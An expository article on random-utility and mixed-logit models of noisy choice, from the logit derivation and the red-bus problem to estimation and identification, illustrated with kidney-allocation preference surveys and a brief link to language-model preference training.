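# Mixed-logit and random-utility models of noisy choice and ambiguous human preferences

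## Utility, noise and the logit formula

A random-utility model describes mathematically how people choose among a few separate options, such as a bus and a car, or two applicants for one job. It assumes that the chooser gives each option a number, called its utility, that a random term raises or lowers each number, and that the chooser takes the option with the highest result. Because of the random term, the model predicts how often people pick each option. Transport planners use such models to forecast traffic, marketers to forecast sales, health economists to learn what the public wants from a health service, and AI researchers to infer from people's choices what a machine should aim for. The most common version is the logit model. Mixed logit extends it by letting the utilities vary between people or occasions.

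In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people online which of two patients should get a kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Participants saw this pair twice a session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 52 people included in the analysis chose A 52.9% of the time and B 47.1%.

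Individually, these people were much more consistent than that. On average, a person gave their own more usual answer 86.4% of the time. If all 52 had answered at random with the same near-even odds, that figure would have been around 60%, so most of the split comes from differences between people. Some of it comes from people changing their own answers. The average person gave their less usual answer about one time in seven, although the researchers had changed only the order of the patients and their features on the screen. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people and other pairs of patients, and found that people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The same thing happens with other kinds of choices and over shorter gaps. According to Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, people reverse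 a substantial fraction of their choices whether the trials are days or minutes apart.

### A weighted sum plus noise

The model starts by giving each patient a number. Write $x_{ik}$ for the value of attribute $k$ (years gained, say, or years waited) for patient $i$, and $w_k$ for the weight of that attribute, meaning how much it counts with the person choosing. The utility of giving the kidney to patient $i$ is then

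$$u_i = w_1 x_{i1} + w_2 x_{i2} + \dots + w_K x_{iK}.$$

For example, suppose a respondent adds 0.1 to a patient's score for each year of life gained, 1.9 for a dependent, 0.15 for each year of waiting and 0.01 for each weekly hour of work, and ignores body weight. Patient A scores 1 + 1.9 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 3.85. Patient B scores 2 + 0 + 0.45 + 0.4 = 2.85, so A leads by 1. A second respondent uses the same weights, except that each year of life gained adds 0.3. For this respondent, A scores 5.85 and B scores 6.85, so B leads by 1.

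The weighted sum restricts the model by assuming that the tenth extra year of life counts as much as the first, and that a dependent counts the same whatever else is true of the patient. Modellers can relax these assumptions by adding terms, but most of the kidney studies keep the plain sum because each weight can then be interpreted directly.

On its own, a weighted sum would have each respondent give the same answer every time. The random-utility model therefore adds a noise term to each option,

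$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

and supposes that the person picks the option with the largest $U_i$. What the noise consists of is left open. It might be something that happens in the respondent's head, such as a lapse of attention or a passing mood. It might also be nothing of the kind. The scientific background paper for the Nobel Prize (2000) in economics, which Daniel McFadden shared for his work on these models, treats the noise as the part of each individual's tastes that the analyst cannot see. On that view every person is perfectly consistent, and the randomness comes from not knowing which person will turn up.

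McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that one person who draws a new utility function at every question is "formally equivalent" to a population of people with fixed but differing utilities, from which an experimenter draws someone new each time. The equivalence depends on the experimenter offering each person a single choice. Surveys of moral preferences usually ask each person many different questions, but almost always on only one occasion, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. Such surveys cannot show whether the same person would answer the same question differently another day. Boerstler and colleagues could check this because they returned to the same people and asked about the same pairs again.

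### From Gumbel noise to the logit formula

To get probabilities out of the model, one has to say what distribution the noise follows. The logit model uses the type I extreme value distribution, or Gumbel distribution, for which

$$\Pr(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t}).$$

The model draws the noise for each option independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right and has a standard deviation of about 1.28.

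Let $\Delta = u_A - u_B$ be A's lead in utility. The respondent picks A when $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + \Delta$. Suppose for a moment that $\varepsilon_A$ has come out at the value $t$. The chance that $\varepsilon_B$ falls below $t + \Delta$ is then $\exp(-e^{-(t+\Delta)})$. Averaging this over all the values that $\varepsilon_A$ might take, each weighted by the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, gives

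$$P(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\!\left[-e^{-t}\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)\right]dt .$$

The substitution $s = e^{-t}$ turns this into an elementary integral:

$$P(A) = \int_0^\infty e^{-s(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}}.$$

The S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ is the logistic function, which gives the logit model its name. It arises because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, which is symmetric even though each Gumbel distribution is skewed. The first respondent above, for whom A's utility is higher by 1, picks A 73% of the time, and the second picks A 27% of the time.

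More than two options need no new idea. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, a set of course notes from the Swiss technical university EPFL, gets there by pitting option $i$ against the best of the rest. The maximum of several independent Gumbel variables is again a Gumbel variable, centred on the logarithm of the sum of the $e^{u_j}$. The contest therefore comes down to two options, which the formula above already covers, and the result is

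$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

Three patients with utilities 2, 1 and 0, for example, would receive the kidney in 67%, 24% and 9% of answers.

That neat property of the maximum is the main reason for choosing Gumbel noise. Nobody derived it from a study of how minds wander. Normally distributed noise, which gives the probit model, is at least as natural, and for two options its curve is hard to tell from the logistic one. But with several options the probit probabilities have no closed formula, and in 1976 McFadden judged that, in the flexible version that interested him, more than four made the computation impractical. McFadden also reports that the choice of Gumbel is forced in one sense: if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only this distribution yields the formula exactly. (The survey calls it the Weibull distribution, a name that statisticians now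 give to something else.)

### One formula, several names

Statisticians know the two-option logit formula as the Bradley–Terry model, which they use to rank players or products from head-to-head results. Each option has a positive score $p_i$, and $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Setting $p_i = e^{u_i}$ gives the logit formula, so a Bradley–Terry score is the exponential of a utility. A utility lead of 1 is a score ratio of about 2.72 to 1, which again gives a 2.72/3.72, or 73%, probability of winning.

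The kidney studies use this version. Taking the logarithm of the odds makes the exponentials disappear:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_k w_k\,(x_{Ak}-x_{Bk}).$$

Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues fit this equation to each respondent's answers by logistic regression, a standard method that finds the weights that make those answers most probable. The equation depends only on differences between the patients. Adding 5 to every patient's utility changes no probability, so the absolute level of a utility has no meaning in the model.

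In machine learning, the formula for many options is called the softmax function. Koyejo notes in *Human Preference Models*, a Stanford lecture, that what choice modellers call utility, researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward) call reward. These researchers call a person who chooses by the formula "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist whose distribution of particles over energy levels has the same shape. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the idea more broadly. A person who compares two routes that a robot might take is choosing between two options. So is a person who switches the robot off instead of leaving it running, and the robot can treat either choice as evidence about what the person values. They also justify the formula without assuming Gumbel noise. If a chooser settles for coming within some margin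 of the best option on average, the formula describes the most random behaviour that still meets that standard.

### Temperature

Jeon and colleagues write the formula with one more parameter, which multiplies every utility:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

Here β is the sensitivity and τ is the temperature, another term from physics, which is the size of the noise relative to utility. The formula gives the following probabilities of picking the better of two options.

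| Utility gap | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

At β = 0, utility has no influence and every option is equally likely. As β grows without limit, the noise vanishes and the probability of choosing the option with the highest utility approaches 1, split equally if several options tie for highest. Under the formula, a person who gives the same answer 86.4% of the time, the average for the kidney pair, behaves as though β times the utility gap were about 1.85. Choices reveal only this product, not β and the gap separately, as Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter*. This is one reason temperature is hard to measure.

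Jeon and colleagues describe β as modelling "how rational the human is", which suits one person working towards one goal but can mislead when β is fitted to a whole population's answers. In the Nobel background paper, the parameter is inversely proportional to the spread of tastes that the analyst did not observe. A low β from a pooled survey can therefore come from respondents who are all perfectly consistent but have different tastes.

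If noise causes the reversals, people should reverse themselves most on pairs with close utilities. This central prediction holds up fairly well, at least within one person. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each respondent's weights, computed the utility gap for each contested pair, and found that stability rose with the gap (a rank correlation of 0.54). But they estimated the weights partly from the same answers whose stability they wanted to explain. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights only from other pairs, and found the same pattern.

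### The red bus and the blue bus

Divide the probability of one option by that of another and the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{\beta(u_i-u_j)}.$$

The odds between $i$ and $j$ do not depend on what other options are available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). This lets an analyst estimate the odds between two options using only the people who chose one of them. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, adds that IIA lets a firm predict the sales of a product that does not exist yet, given only its attributes.

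It is also false in some simple cases. Suppose commuters are evenly split between driving and taking a red bus, and the bus company paints half its buses blue. The blue bus has the same utility as the red one, so the logit formula gives car, red bus and blue bus a third each (Bierlaire, *Nested logit*). This means a third of drivers would switch to the bus because of the paint. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and the other half to split between the two colours. McFadden gives a similar example with a pony and two bicycles, where the pony should keep its half and each bicycle should get a quarter. Gérard Debreu first raised this objection in 1960, and Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

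The problem arises because plain logit treats the noise terms as independent. Someone with an unobserved liking for buses likes red and blue ones alike, so the noise terms for the two buses should be correlated. The problem can also arise on a transplant list. If a third patient almost identical to B is added, plain logit reduces A's share of the kidneys, even if the people who favoured A did so because A had waited longest and still has. One repair is to group similar options in a "nest". In Bierlaire's bus example, the car's share is then between a third and a half, depending on how strongly the noise terms for the two buses are correlated. Another repair is mixed logit, which represents a liking for both buses as a weight that varies from person to person.

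The objection can still apply to kidney surveys, even though most show only two patients at a time. For pairs, the formula implies that odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Each person's answers may follow this rule even when the pooled answers do not. Suppose three perfectly consistent people rank the patients A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of utilities with independent noise can produce these proportions.

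Economists have often blamed failures of the model on complexity, meaning that some pairs are harder to compare than others even when their utilities are equally far apart. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, built a test that allows for differences between people and for differences in difficulty. In both cases Si examined, differences between people were enough to explain the violations. Complexity may still affect choices, but pooled data can make differences between people look like difficulty in comparing options.

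### Where the model came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the random-utility idea in 1927, with normal noise, to describe how people judge which of two stimuli is greater. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce took the independence of irrelevant alternatives as an axiom, without assuming any noise. He proved that anyone who obeys it must choose each option with probability proportional to a positive score. In 1960 H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak brought both lines of work into economics and showed that every model of Luce's kind can be derived from a random-utility model.

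McFadden connected these results to economic theory and data in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper that appeared in print in 1974. Logit formulas for several options already existed. McFadden's new step was to derive one from a population of people who each maximise their own utility, with weights that an analyst could estimate. McFadden later recalled in ACCESS Magazine, a transport research magazine, applying the method to travel around Pittsburgh, starting in 1971.

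Economists can study commuting from records of real choices, which they call revealed preference. Almost nobody has a record of allocating kidneys, so research on allocation relies on choice experiments, which are surveys in which people repeatedly choose between described options whose attributes the researcher varies by design. This variation lets the researcher estimate the weight of each attribute. If every patient with dependents had also waited a long time, no number of answers could show which of the two had influenced the respondents. Boerstler and colleagues set most attribute values at random for this reason. Their simpler study had four attributes with three levels each, which makes 81 possible patients and 6,561 ordered pairs. A respondent who finished all ten sessions had seen at most 600 of those pairs, and the weighted sum is used to predict choices for the rest. However, the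 choices are hypothetical, and a respondent who takes seven seconds over a pair on a screen may not weigh the attributes as a transplant committee would.

### Four readings of a 50/50 split

Suppose a survey of this kind splits evenly between two patients. The logit formula fits the result perfectly with a utility gap of zero. But at least four different situations would produce the same split, and whoever writes the allocation rule should respond to them differently.

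The respondents may each have a view but make errors through haste or inattention. If so, an allocation rule should recover the view and discard the noise. But carelessness great enough to produce an even split should also cause errors on easy questions, yet in the kidney study more than 99% of the 52 participants' answers agreed on three pairs that the researchers had built to be uncontroversial.

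The respondents may instead be undecided. They have looked carefully and cannot decide, but click on one patient because they must choose one. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, collect several reasons for indecision from psychology and philosophy. The patients may seem too alike, both or neither may seem to deserve the kidney, or each may be better in some respects and worse in others. A utility gap of zero naturally describes only the first of these. A person torn between ten years of one patient's life and another patient's dependent may also choose each patient half the time, but would hardly call them equivalent.

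The third possibility is that people disagree. The two invented respondents from earlier, one with A ahead by 1 and the other with B ahead by 1, average to 50% at every temperature. Raising β from 1 to 3 makes each respondent 95% consistent, but the pooled figure stays at 50%. Answering more carefully can't remove this split, and a rule that treats it as noise overrides half the public. A person can also disagree with their own earlier answer. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a changed answer reflects fatigue or a considered change of mind, since only the second gives a reason to change the rule. Values and noise may also be correlated, for example if the people who favour B are more erratic. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that a model which allows such a link can reproduce more patterns of pooled behaviour than one which assumes that preferences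 and noise are independent, so the same data rule out less.

Finally, respondents may want a lottery. Someone who thinks that two people who need the kidney should each have a chance may answer A on one occasion and B on another, because that is the closest the survey allows to a lottery. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) lists both mistakes and a preference for randomization as reasons why one person's choices vary. McElfresh and colleagues found that people often choose to flip a coin even between patients they do not regard as equal, which suggests that they do not use the coin only to break ties.

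A wish to have a lottery decide is the only interpretation of noisy choice that falls outside random utility. In any random-utility model, adding an option to the list can never make an existing option more popular. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) proves that people who randomize on purpose must sometimes break this rule, because a new option can make an existing one more attractive as part of a mix. In principle, researchers could use this rule to test for deliberate randomization, but they would need choices from lists of different lengths, which a survey that always shows two patients and requires choosing one doesn't provide.

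## Mathematical results: what mixed logit can represent and how it is estimated

Plain logit gives everyone the same weights and treats every departure from them as noise. In mixed logit the weights vary across the population according to a mixing distribution $G$. Each person chooses by the logit formula with their own weights, and a survey of the population shows the average:

$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{w\cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{w\cdot x_j}}\; dG(w).$$

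Here $w\cdot x_i$ is the weighted sum of option $i$'s attributes, and the integral averages over all possible weights, counting each as often as $G$ says it occurs. If the population has only two kinds of people, the integral is the ordinary average of two logit probabilities. The sensitivity β is missing because it only multiplies the weights, so a person with large weights is one whose choices follow the attributes closely. (Some models keep the ratios between the weights fixed and let only β vary.)

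### Asking the same person twice

Suppose respondents choose between patients A and B, who are alike except that A has one more unit of some attribute. Half the respondents give this attribute a weight of +2 and half give it −2. The first half picks A 88% of the time and the second half 12%, so the group splits 50/50. A group whose members all give it a weight of zero would also split 50/50. If each person answers this question only once, we can't tell the two groups apart, however many people we ask.

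If everyone answers the question again, a respondent with a weight of +2 or −2 gives the same answer both times with probability $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.79$, compared with 0.5 for an indifferent respondent. Repeated answers therefore distinguish disagreement between respondents from noise in each respondent's choices.

The model reproduces this only if the average comes last. Once a person's weights are given, their answers are independent, because the noise is fresh each time. The probability of answering A twice is 0.776 for a person with weight +2 and 0.014 for a person with weight −2, which averages to 0.395. Averaging first and multiplying afterwards gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as if a stranger had sat down to answer the second question. For $T$ answers $i_1,\dots,i_T$ by one person, the product therefore goes inside the integral:

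$$P(i_1,\dots,i_T) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{w\cdot x_{i_t}}}{\sum_j e^{w\cdot x_{jt}}}\; dG(w).$$

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a version of this that does not depend on the logit formula. If an answer of A scores +1 and an answer of B scores −1, the covariance between two answers by the same person equals the variance between people in their average answer, which they call persistent disagreement. It is 0.58 in the example above and zero if everyone is indifferent. A simpler way to measure it is to compare how often two different people give different answers (here 50%) with how often one person does when asked twice (21%). The gap is always half the persistent disagreement.

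The repeated kidney pair from Boerstler and colleagues gives a rough estimate of persistent disagreement. At the average consistency of 86.4%, two answers by the same person differed at most about a quarter of the time, while answers by two different people differed about half the time. Persistent disagreement was therefore about 0.5 or more, on a scale where 1 would mean a public divided into two perfectly consistent groups.

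Repeating a question cannot distinguish undecided respondents who pick a side at random from people whose answers are pure noise, because both agree with themselves half the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that single forced answers cannot separate noise, disagreement and hidden lack of preference, that repeats measure only the disagreement, and that an option to abstain measures only the lack of preference. They also simulated three kinds of question that produced the same single answers but required the analyst to do different things: average out the noise, treat people differently, or ask more. A rule that used only single answers did little better than guessing at telling the three kinds apart. Only repeats and abstentions together reliably identified all three.

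The result assumes that people's views are stable between the two questions and that the second answer does not depend on the first. A respondent who repeats a remembered answer to be consistent will appear to have a firm view, while one who reconsiders and changes sides will appear noisy.

### Adding a duplicate

Varying weights also reduce the red bus problem. Suppose half the respondents have a weight of +4 on the attribute that distinguishes patient A from patient B, and the other half have a weight of −4. A gets 98.2% of the answers from one half and 1.8% from the other, so 50% overall. If we add a third patient identical to B, A's share falls to 96.5% in the half that favours A and to 0.9% in the half that favours B. The overall share falls from 50% to about 49%. In plain logit with equal utilities, it would fall to 33%.

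The independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds within each half, but the average need not satisfy it. Most people who favour A would never have picked B, so adding a second B barely reduces A's share.

The repair is only partial, however. With weights of +2 and −2, the duplicate lowers A's share to 42.5%. The model still draws each person's noise independently for B and its copy, which gives the pair two chances of a high draw. Mixed logit handles duplicates well only to the extent that variation in choices comes from the weights rather than the noise.

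### The McFadden–Train theorem

McFadden and Train (2000) proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that mixed logit can approximate almost any random-utility model. For any margin of error, however small, some mixed logit model gives choice probabilities within that margin of the original model's on every list of options. The theorem assumes that attributes and personal characteristics stay within bounded ranges, that lists have no more than some fixed number of options, all distinguishable by their recorded attributes, that utility changes continuously, and that exact ties have probability zero.

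The analyst must be free to choose any mixing distribution and to decide how the attributes enter the weighted sum, which may include their squares, products and higher powers.

The proof first approximates each person's utility with a polynomial in the attributes, whose coefficients vary from person to person. It then adds very small Gumbel noise to the utility of every option, so each person's choice follows a logit model. Since ties have probability zero, sufficiently small noise almost never changes which option has the highest utility.

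The theorem does not specify how many powers to include or what shape the mixing distribution should have. According to *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018), Kenneth Train later called it "an existence proof only".

In practice, many researchers use the original attributes without adding powers of them, which can seriously restrict the model. For example, suppose three patients have waited one, two and three years, and waiting time is the model's only attribute. People with a positive weight put the longest wait first, and people with a negative weight put the shortest first. Nobody puts the middle patient first except through noise, so the model can never give that patient more than a third of the answers, whatever the mixing distribution. Adding the square of waiting time removes this limit. A person with a weight of 4 on years and −1 on years squared gives the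 three patients scores of 3, 4 and 3.

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) gives the exact condition under which mixed logit can approximate every random-utility model when people choose from pairs and triples of a fixed set of options. The condition is that no option's attributes are a weighted average of the others', where the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. Roughly, the number of attributes, including any added powers, must be at least the number of options minus one. Giving each option its own constant does not remove this requirement. The simpler kidney study had 81 possible patients, so a plain weighted sum of its four attributes has far fewer than the 80 needed to approximate every random-utility model.

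The same paper applies the condition to sales data on four DVDs with two attributes, and finds that the model cannot represent half of all possible rankings of the four. It then considers a shop that must stop selling one of two products. Buyers of the first would switch to a profitable alternative, while buyers of the second would leave. The model cannot represent the switch, so the shop may drop the second product instead of the first and lose a quarter of its customers.

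### Why a good fit does not explain the variation

With enough attributes, mixed logit can fit nearly any random-utility data, so a good fit is weak evidence about why answers vary. Suppose everyone has the same values and their answers differ only because of passing, normally distributed noise. McFadden and Train point out that mixed logit can imitate such a model by using the normal noise as the mixing distribution. The estimated weights then vary widely even though everyone's values are the same. McFadden and Train therefore say the model can be read either as a description of varying tastes or simply as a flexible approximation.

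McFadden and Train's simulations also show the reverse problem, in which real differences between people look like noise. They generated 1,000 surveys, each with 1,000 choices among three options. Half the simulated people had a weight of 1.5 on one attribute and half had −0.5. A test for varying weights, set to allow 10% false alarms, detected the difference in only 15.6% of the surveys. They conclude that this kind of disagreement is hard to distinguish from extra noise. Detection rose to 52.4% when people differed in which of two attributes they cared about, with half giving the attributes weights of 2 and 0 and half giving them 0 and 2.

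They found the same ambiguity in a survey of 4,654 people who each chose among six vehicles running on petrol, electricity or other fuels. The estimated weight on vehicle size averaged 1.4 with a standard deviation of 7.5. Spreads this large suggested to them that the random weights reflected unrecorded similarities between vehicles as well as differences in taste.

### What no random-utility model allows

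Under mixed logit, adding an option never raises another option's share, whatever the mixing distribution. This holds for any random-utility model without ties, because such a model is equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings. Once the noise and the weights are fixed, the chooser has a complete order from best to worst. An option's share is the probability of drawing a ranking that puts it above every other available option, and adding an option cannot raise that probability because the original option must then outrank one more alternative.

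Analysts can avoid the rule by letting an option's score depend on what else is on the list. McFadden and Train mention one such model, nicknamed "mother logit", which can fit data that violate random utility. But the rule is then no longer a testable prediction of the model.

### Axioms for random-coefficients logit

The approximation theorem shows that mixed logit is flexible enough. *Independence of Irrelevant Decisions in Stochastic Choice* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to use it instead of another flexible model. The paper considers every rule that assigns choice probabilities to options described by several amounts, and imposes three axioms.

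- **Monotonicity.** An option that is at least as good as another in every respect is at least as likely to be chosen.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in the amounts change the probabilities only slightly.
- **Independence of irrelevant decisions.** If two decisions do not affect each other's payoffs, the predicted shares for one are the same whether or not the analyst models the other.

Their example of the last axiom is a shopper who buys soap and milk. An analyst for a soap company should get the same soap forecast whether or not the model includes milk. The axiom differs from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns other soaps on the same shelf. It allows the two purchases to be correlated, so careful soap buyers may be careful milk buyers too. It doesn't apply if the decisions interact, as they would for a respondent who favours the younger patient today because an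 older one got yesterday's kidney.

Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that random-coefficients logit with non-negative weights is the only kind of rule that satisfies all three. (If each option has a single payoff, only the sensitivity can vary.)

A simpler case shows where the exponential comes from. Assume that unrelated decisions are fully independent, and that A is worth 3 units more than B. Bundle this choice with three unrelated small ones, each between 0 and 1 unit, in which the chooser takes 1 with probability $q$. "A and three zeros" is worth the same as "B and three ones", so by monotonicity both bundles are equally likely:

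$$P(A)\,(1-q)^3 = P(B)\,q^3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^3.$$

Each unit of advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is the logit formula. For the general theorem, Sandomirskiy and colleagues drop full independence and use a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. It shows that the choices in a long run of interchangeable decisions behave as if they were independent once some hidden quantity is fixed. Here that quantity is the chooser's weights, and averaging over them gives mixed logit.

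When the noise is normally distributed, adding an unrelated decision to the model can change the forecast for the original one. In a probit model where one option is worth 1 unit more than the other, the better option gets 76% of choices. If the model also includes an identical but unrelated decision, with separate noise for each of the four combinations of options, the better option's predicted share in the first decision rises to 79%.

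In surveys about allocation, the restriction to non-negative weights allows one respondent to give an extra year of life 0.1 points and another to give it 0.3, but it excludes the population with weights of +2 and −2, because monotonicity assumes that everyone agrees which direction is better. These axioms therefore do not support the model when respondents disagree about whether an attribute should count for or against a patient.

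### Estimating the mixing distribution

The integral in the mixed logit formula rarely has an exact solution, so software approximates it with random draws. The most common method is maximum simulated likelihood.

1. Choose a family of mixing distributions, such as normal distributions with unknown means and spreads.
2. Draw a set of standard random numbers for each respondent and keep them fixed from now on.
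3. Guess the means and spreads, and use them to convert each draw into a set of weights.
4. For each draw, compute the logit probability of every answer that the respondent gave and multiply these together. Average the products over the draws.
5. Add up the logarithms of these averages over all respondents.
6. Change the guess and repeat from step 3 until the total is as high as possible.

In the repeated-question example, an analyst might assume normal weights with a mean of zero and, for simplicity, use only the draws −1, 0 and 1. With a guessed spread of 2, these become weights of −2, 0 and 2. The probability of answering A twice is then 0.014, 0.25 and 0.776 respectively, or 0.35 on average. The probability of answering A and then B averages 0.15. With a guessed spread of zero, both probabilities are 0.25. If 79% of respondents repeat their answer, the data are more probable under the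 larger spread, so the estimate moves towards it.

Real applications need many more draws. McFadden and Train used 250 per observation for the vehicle survey. Although the simulated average is unbiased, its logarithm is biased, and the bias disappears only if the number of draws grows faster than the square root of the sample size. Evenly spread sequences can be more accurate than independent random draws. The draws stay fixed because new ones at each step would make the total jump even when the guess barely changed.

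Hierarchical Bayes fits the same kind of model without searching for a maximum. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the population's average weights and their spread. The software draws plausible weights for each respondent, given that respondent's answers and the current average and spread. It then draws a new average and spread, given everyone's current weights. After thousands of repetitions of these two steps, the draws describe the population, each individual, and the uncertainty about both. The results depend somewhat on the prior, especially when there are few respondents or few answers from each.

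### Estimates for individuals

Simulated likelihood gives a picture of the population, but Bayes' rule can turn it into an estimate for one person. Write $g(w)$ for the density of the mixing distribution. After seeing a person's answers, the distribution of their weights is

$$h(w \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid w)\; g(w)}{P(\text{answers})}.$$

In the population with weights of +2 and −2, a person who answers A once is 88% likely to have a weight of +2, and a second A raises this to 98%. One A and one B leave the two weights equally likely, so the person's average estimated weight is zero, which nobody in this population has. An analyst who looks only at the average would wrongly conclude that the person is indifferent, when in fact their opinion is unknown.

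Wickramasekera, Rowen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Average*, applied the method to 350 people in the UK with ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease. Each answered nine questions, choosing each time between two operations and continued medication. Plain logit gave medication a positive weight of 0.64, which suggests that patients lean towards it. Mixed logit with normal weights gave an average of −0.57 and a standard deviation of 4.0. Under that distribution about 44% of patients have a positive weight, so neither average is a good guide to any one patient's preference. The individual estimates divided patients into three groups, those who wanted medication, those who were roughly indifferent, and those who wanted to avoid it. For a set of realistic treatments, the model gave one patient a 98% chance of choosing medication and another a 0.09% chance.

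The three groups are not necessarily three kinds of patient, because individual estimates based on a few answers each can cluster even when the population varies smoothly. For example, two answers to the same question allow only three results (two As, two Bs, or one of each), so they produce at most three different estimates. Nine varied questions allow many more, but this kind of clustering is still possible.

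Each person's estimate also uses data from the whole population, so the estimate for someone who answers few questions is close to the population average. Wickramasekera and colleagues put each person's average weights into the logit formula, which ignores the remaining uncertainty about those weights. They did not compare their predictions with real treatment decisions, but they cite studies that made such comparisons, including one on latent tuberculosis in which individual weights from hierarchical Bayes correctly predicted 83% of participants' decisions.

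### Normal, lognormal or latent classes

Most health surveys use normally distributed weights. A normal distribution allows weights of either sign, which suits attributes that some people like and others dislike. But when people presumably agree on whether an attribute is good or bad, it still gives some of them a weight with an implausible sign. A lognormal distribution keeps every weight on one side of zero, but its long tail gives some people extreme weights. *MixDPO* (2026), which applies mixed logit to language model training, also lists bounded distributions and mixtures of several normals among the common choices.

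The colitis study fitted both forms. The table compares what they imply about the weight on one percentage point of risk of short-term complications. The medians and the last row follow from the fitted distributions.

| | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | −0.026 | −0.039 |
| Median weight | −0.026 | −0.010 |
| Standard deviation | 0.024 | 0.152 |
| Patients who like higher risk | 14% | 0% |

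The model with lognormal weights on several attributes fitted the answers better. The median patient's dislike of complications is more than twice as large under the normal distribution, although the mean is larger under the lognormal. Wickramasekera and colleagues found the individual estimates broadly similar under both models, with the clearest differences in the tails. The choice of distribution can matter more in an allocation survey, where a lognormal weight on having dependents would assume in advance that nobody counts dependents against a patient.

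A latent class model replaces the smooth distribution with a few groups, each with its own weights. To fit it, software commonly starts with guessed groups and uses Bayes' rule to compute each respondent's probability of belonging to each one. It then re-estimates each group's weights, counting each respondent in proportion to that probability, and repeats both steps until little changes. The result is easy to describe ("a third of respondents care mainly about waiting time"), and McFadden and Train report that a few classes often capture complicated patterns. However, the method divides a smooth range of opinion into groups as readily as it finds real ones.

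The analyst must also decide how many groups to use. Adding groups leaves fewer choices unexplained, so Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, minimises the number of groups and the number of unexplained choices together. Liang proves that this can recover the true number of groups exactly when people imperfectly maximise one of a small number of preferences.

A finer approach spreads many points over the space of possible weights. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, fix the points in advance and compute the logit probabilities at each. They then estimate the share of people at each point by linear regression, requiring that the shares not be negative and that they sum to one. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* proposes estimating the positions of the points as well, which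 can approximate a distribution of any shape but requires estimating many more parameters.

### When the data determine the mixing distribution

A mixing distribution is identified if it is the only one that would fit unlimited data. In *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved that the mixing distribution is identified for choices among several options, without assuming that it is normal or has any other particular shape. Their proof requires the attributes to vary only over a small range, while earlier results for related models relied on attributes that took extreme values.

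Surveys of pairs, however, cannot identify the mixing distribution from one answer per person when weights may have either sign and the model uses only differences between attributes. In the earlier population, where half the people have a weight of +2 and half have −2, the two halves cancel out whatever the difference between A and B, so the group splits evenly, as if everyone were indifferent. The same happens with any mixing distribution that is symmetric around zero.

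Repeating the question solves this problem, as shown above, and adding a third option can also help. If the list contains A, B and a copy of B, A gets 42.5% in the divided population and 33% in the indifferent one, even if each person answers only once. But this relies on the assumption of independent Gumbel noise, since noise correlated between B and its copy would also raise A's share.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, raise the same issue for language models, which developers usually train on people's choices between two responses. According to the summary of their argument in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), such choices can mix the preferences of different groups in ways that nobody can separate without further structure. Chidambaram and colleagues propose comparisons among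 three responses.

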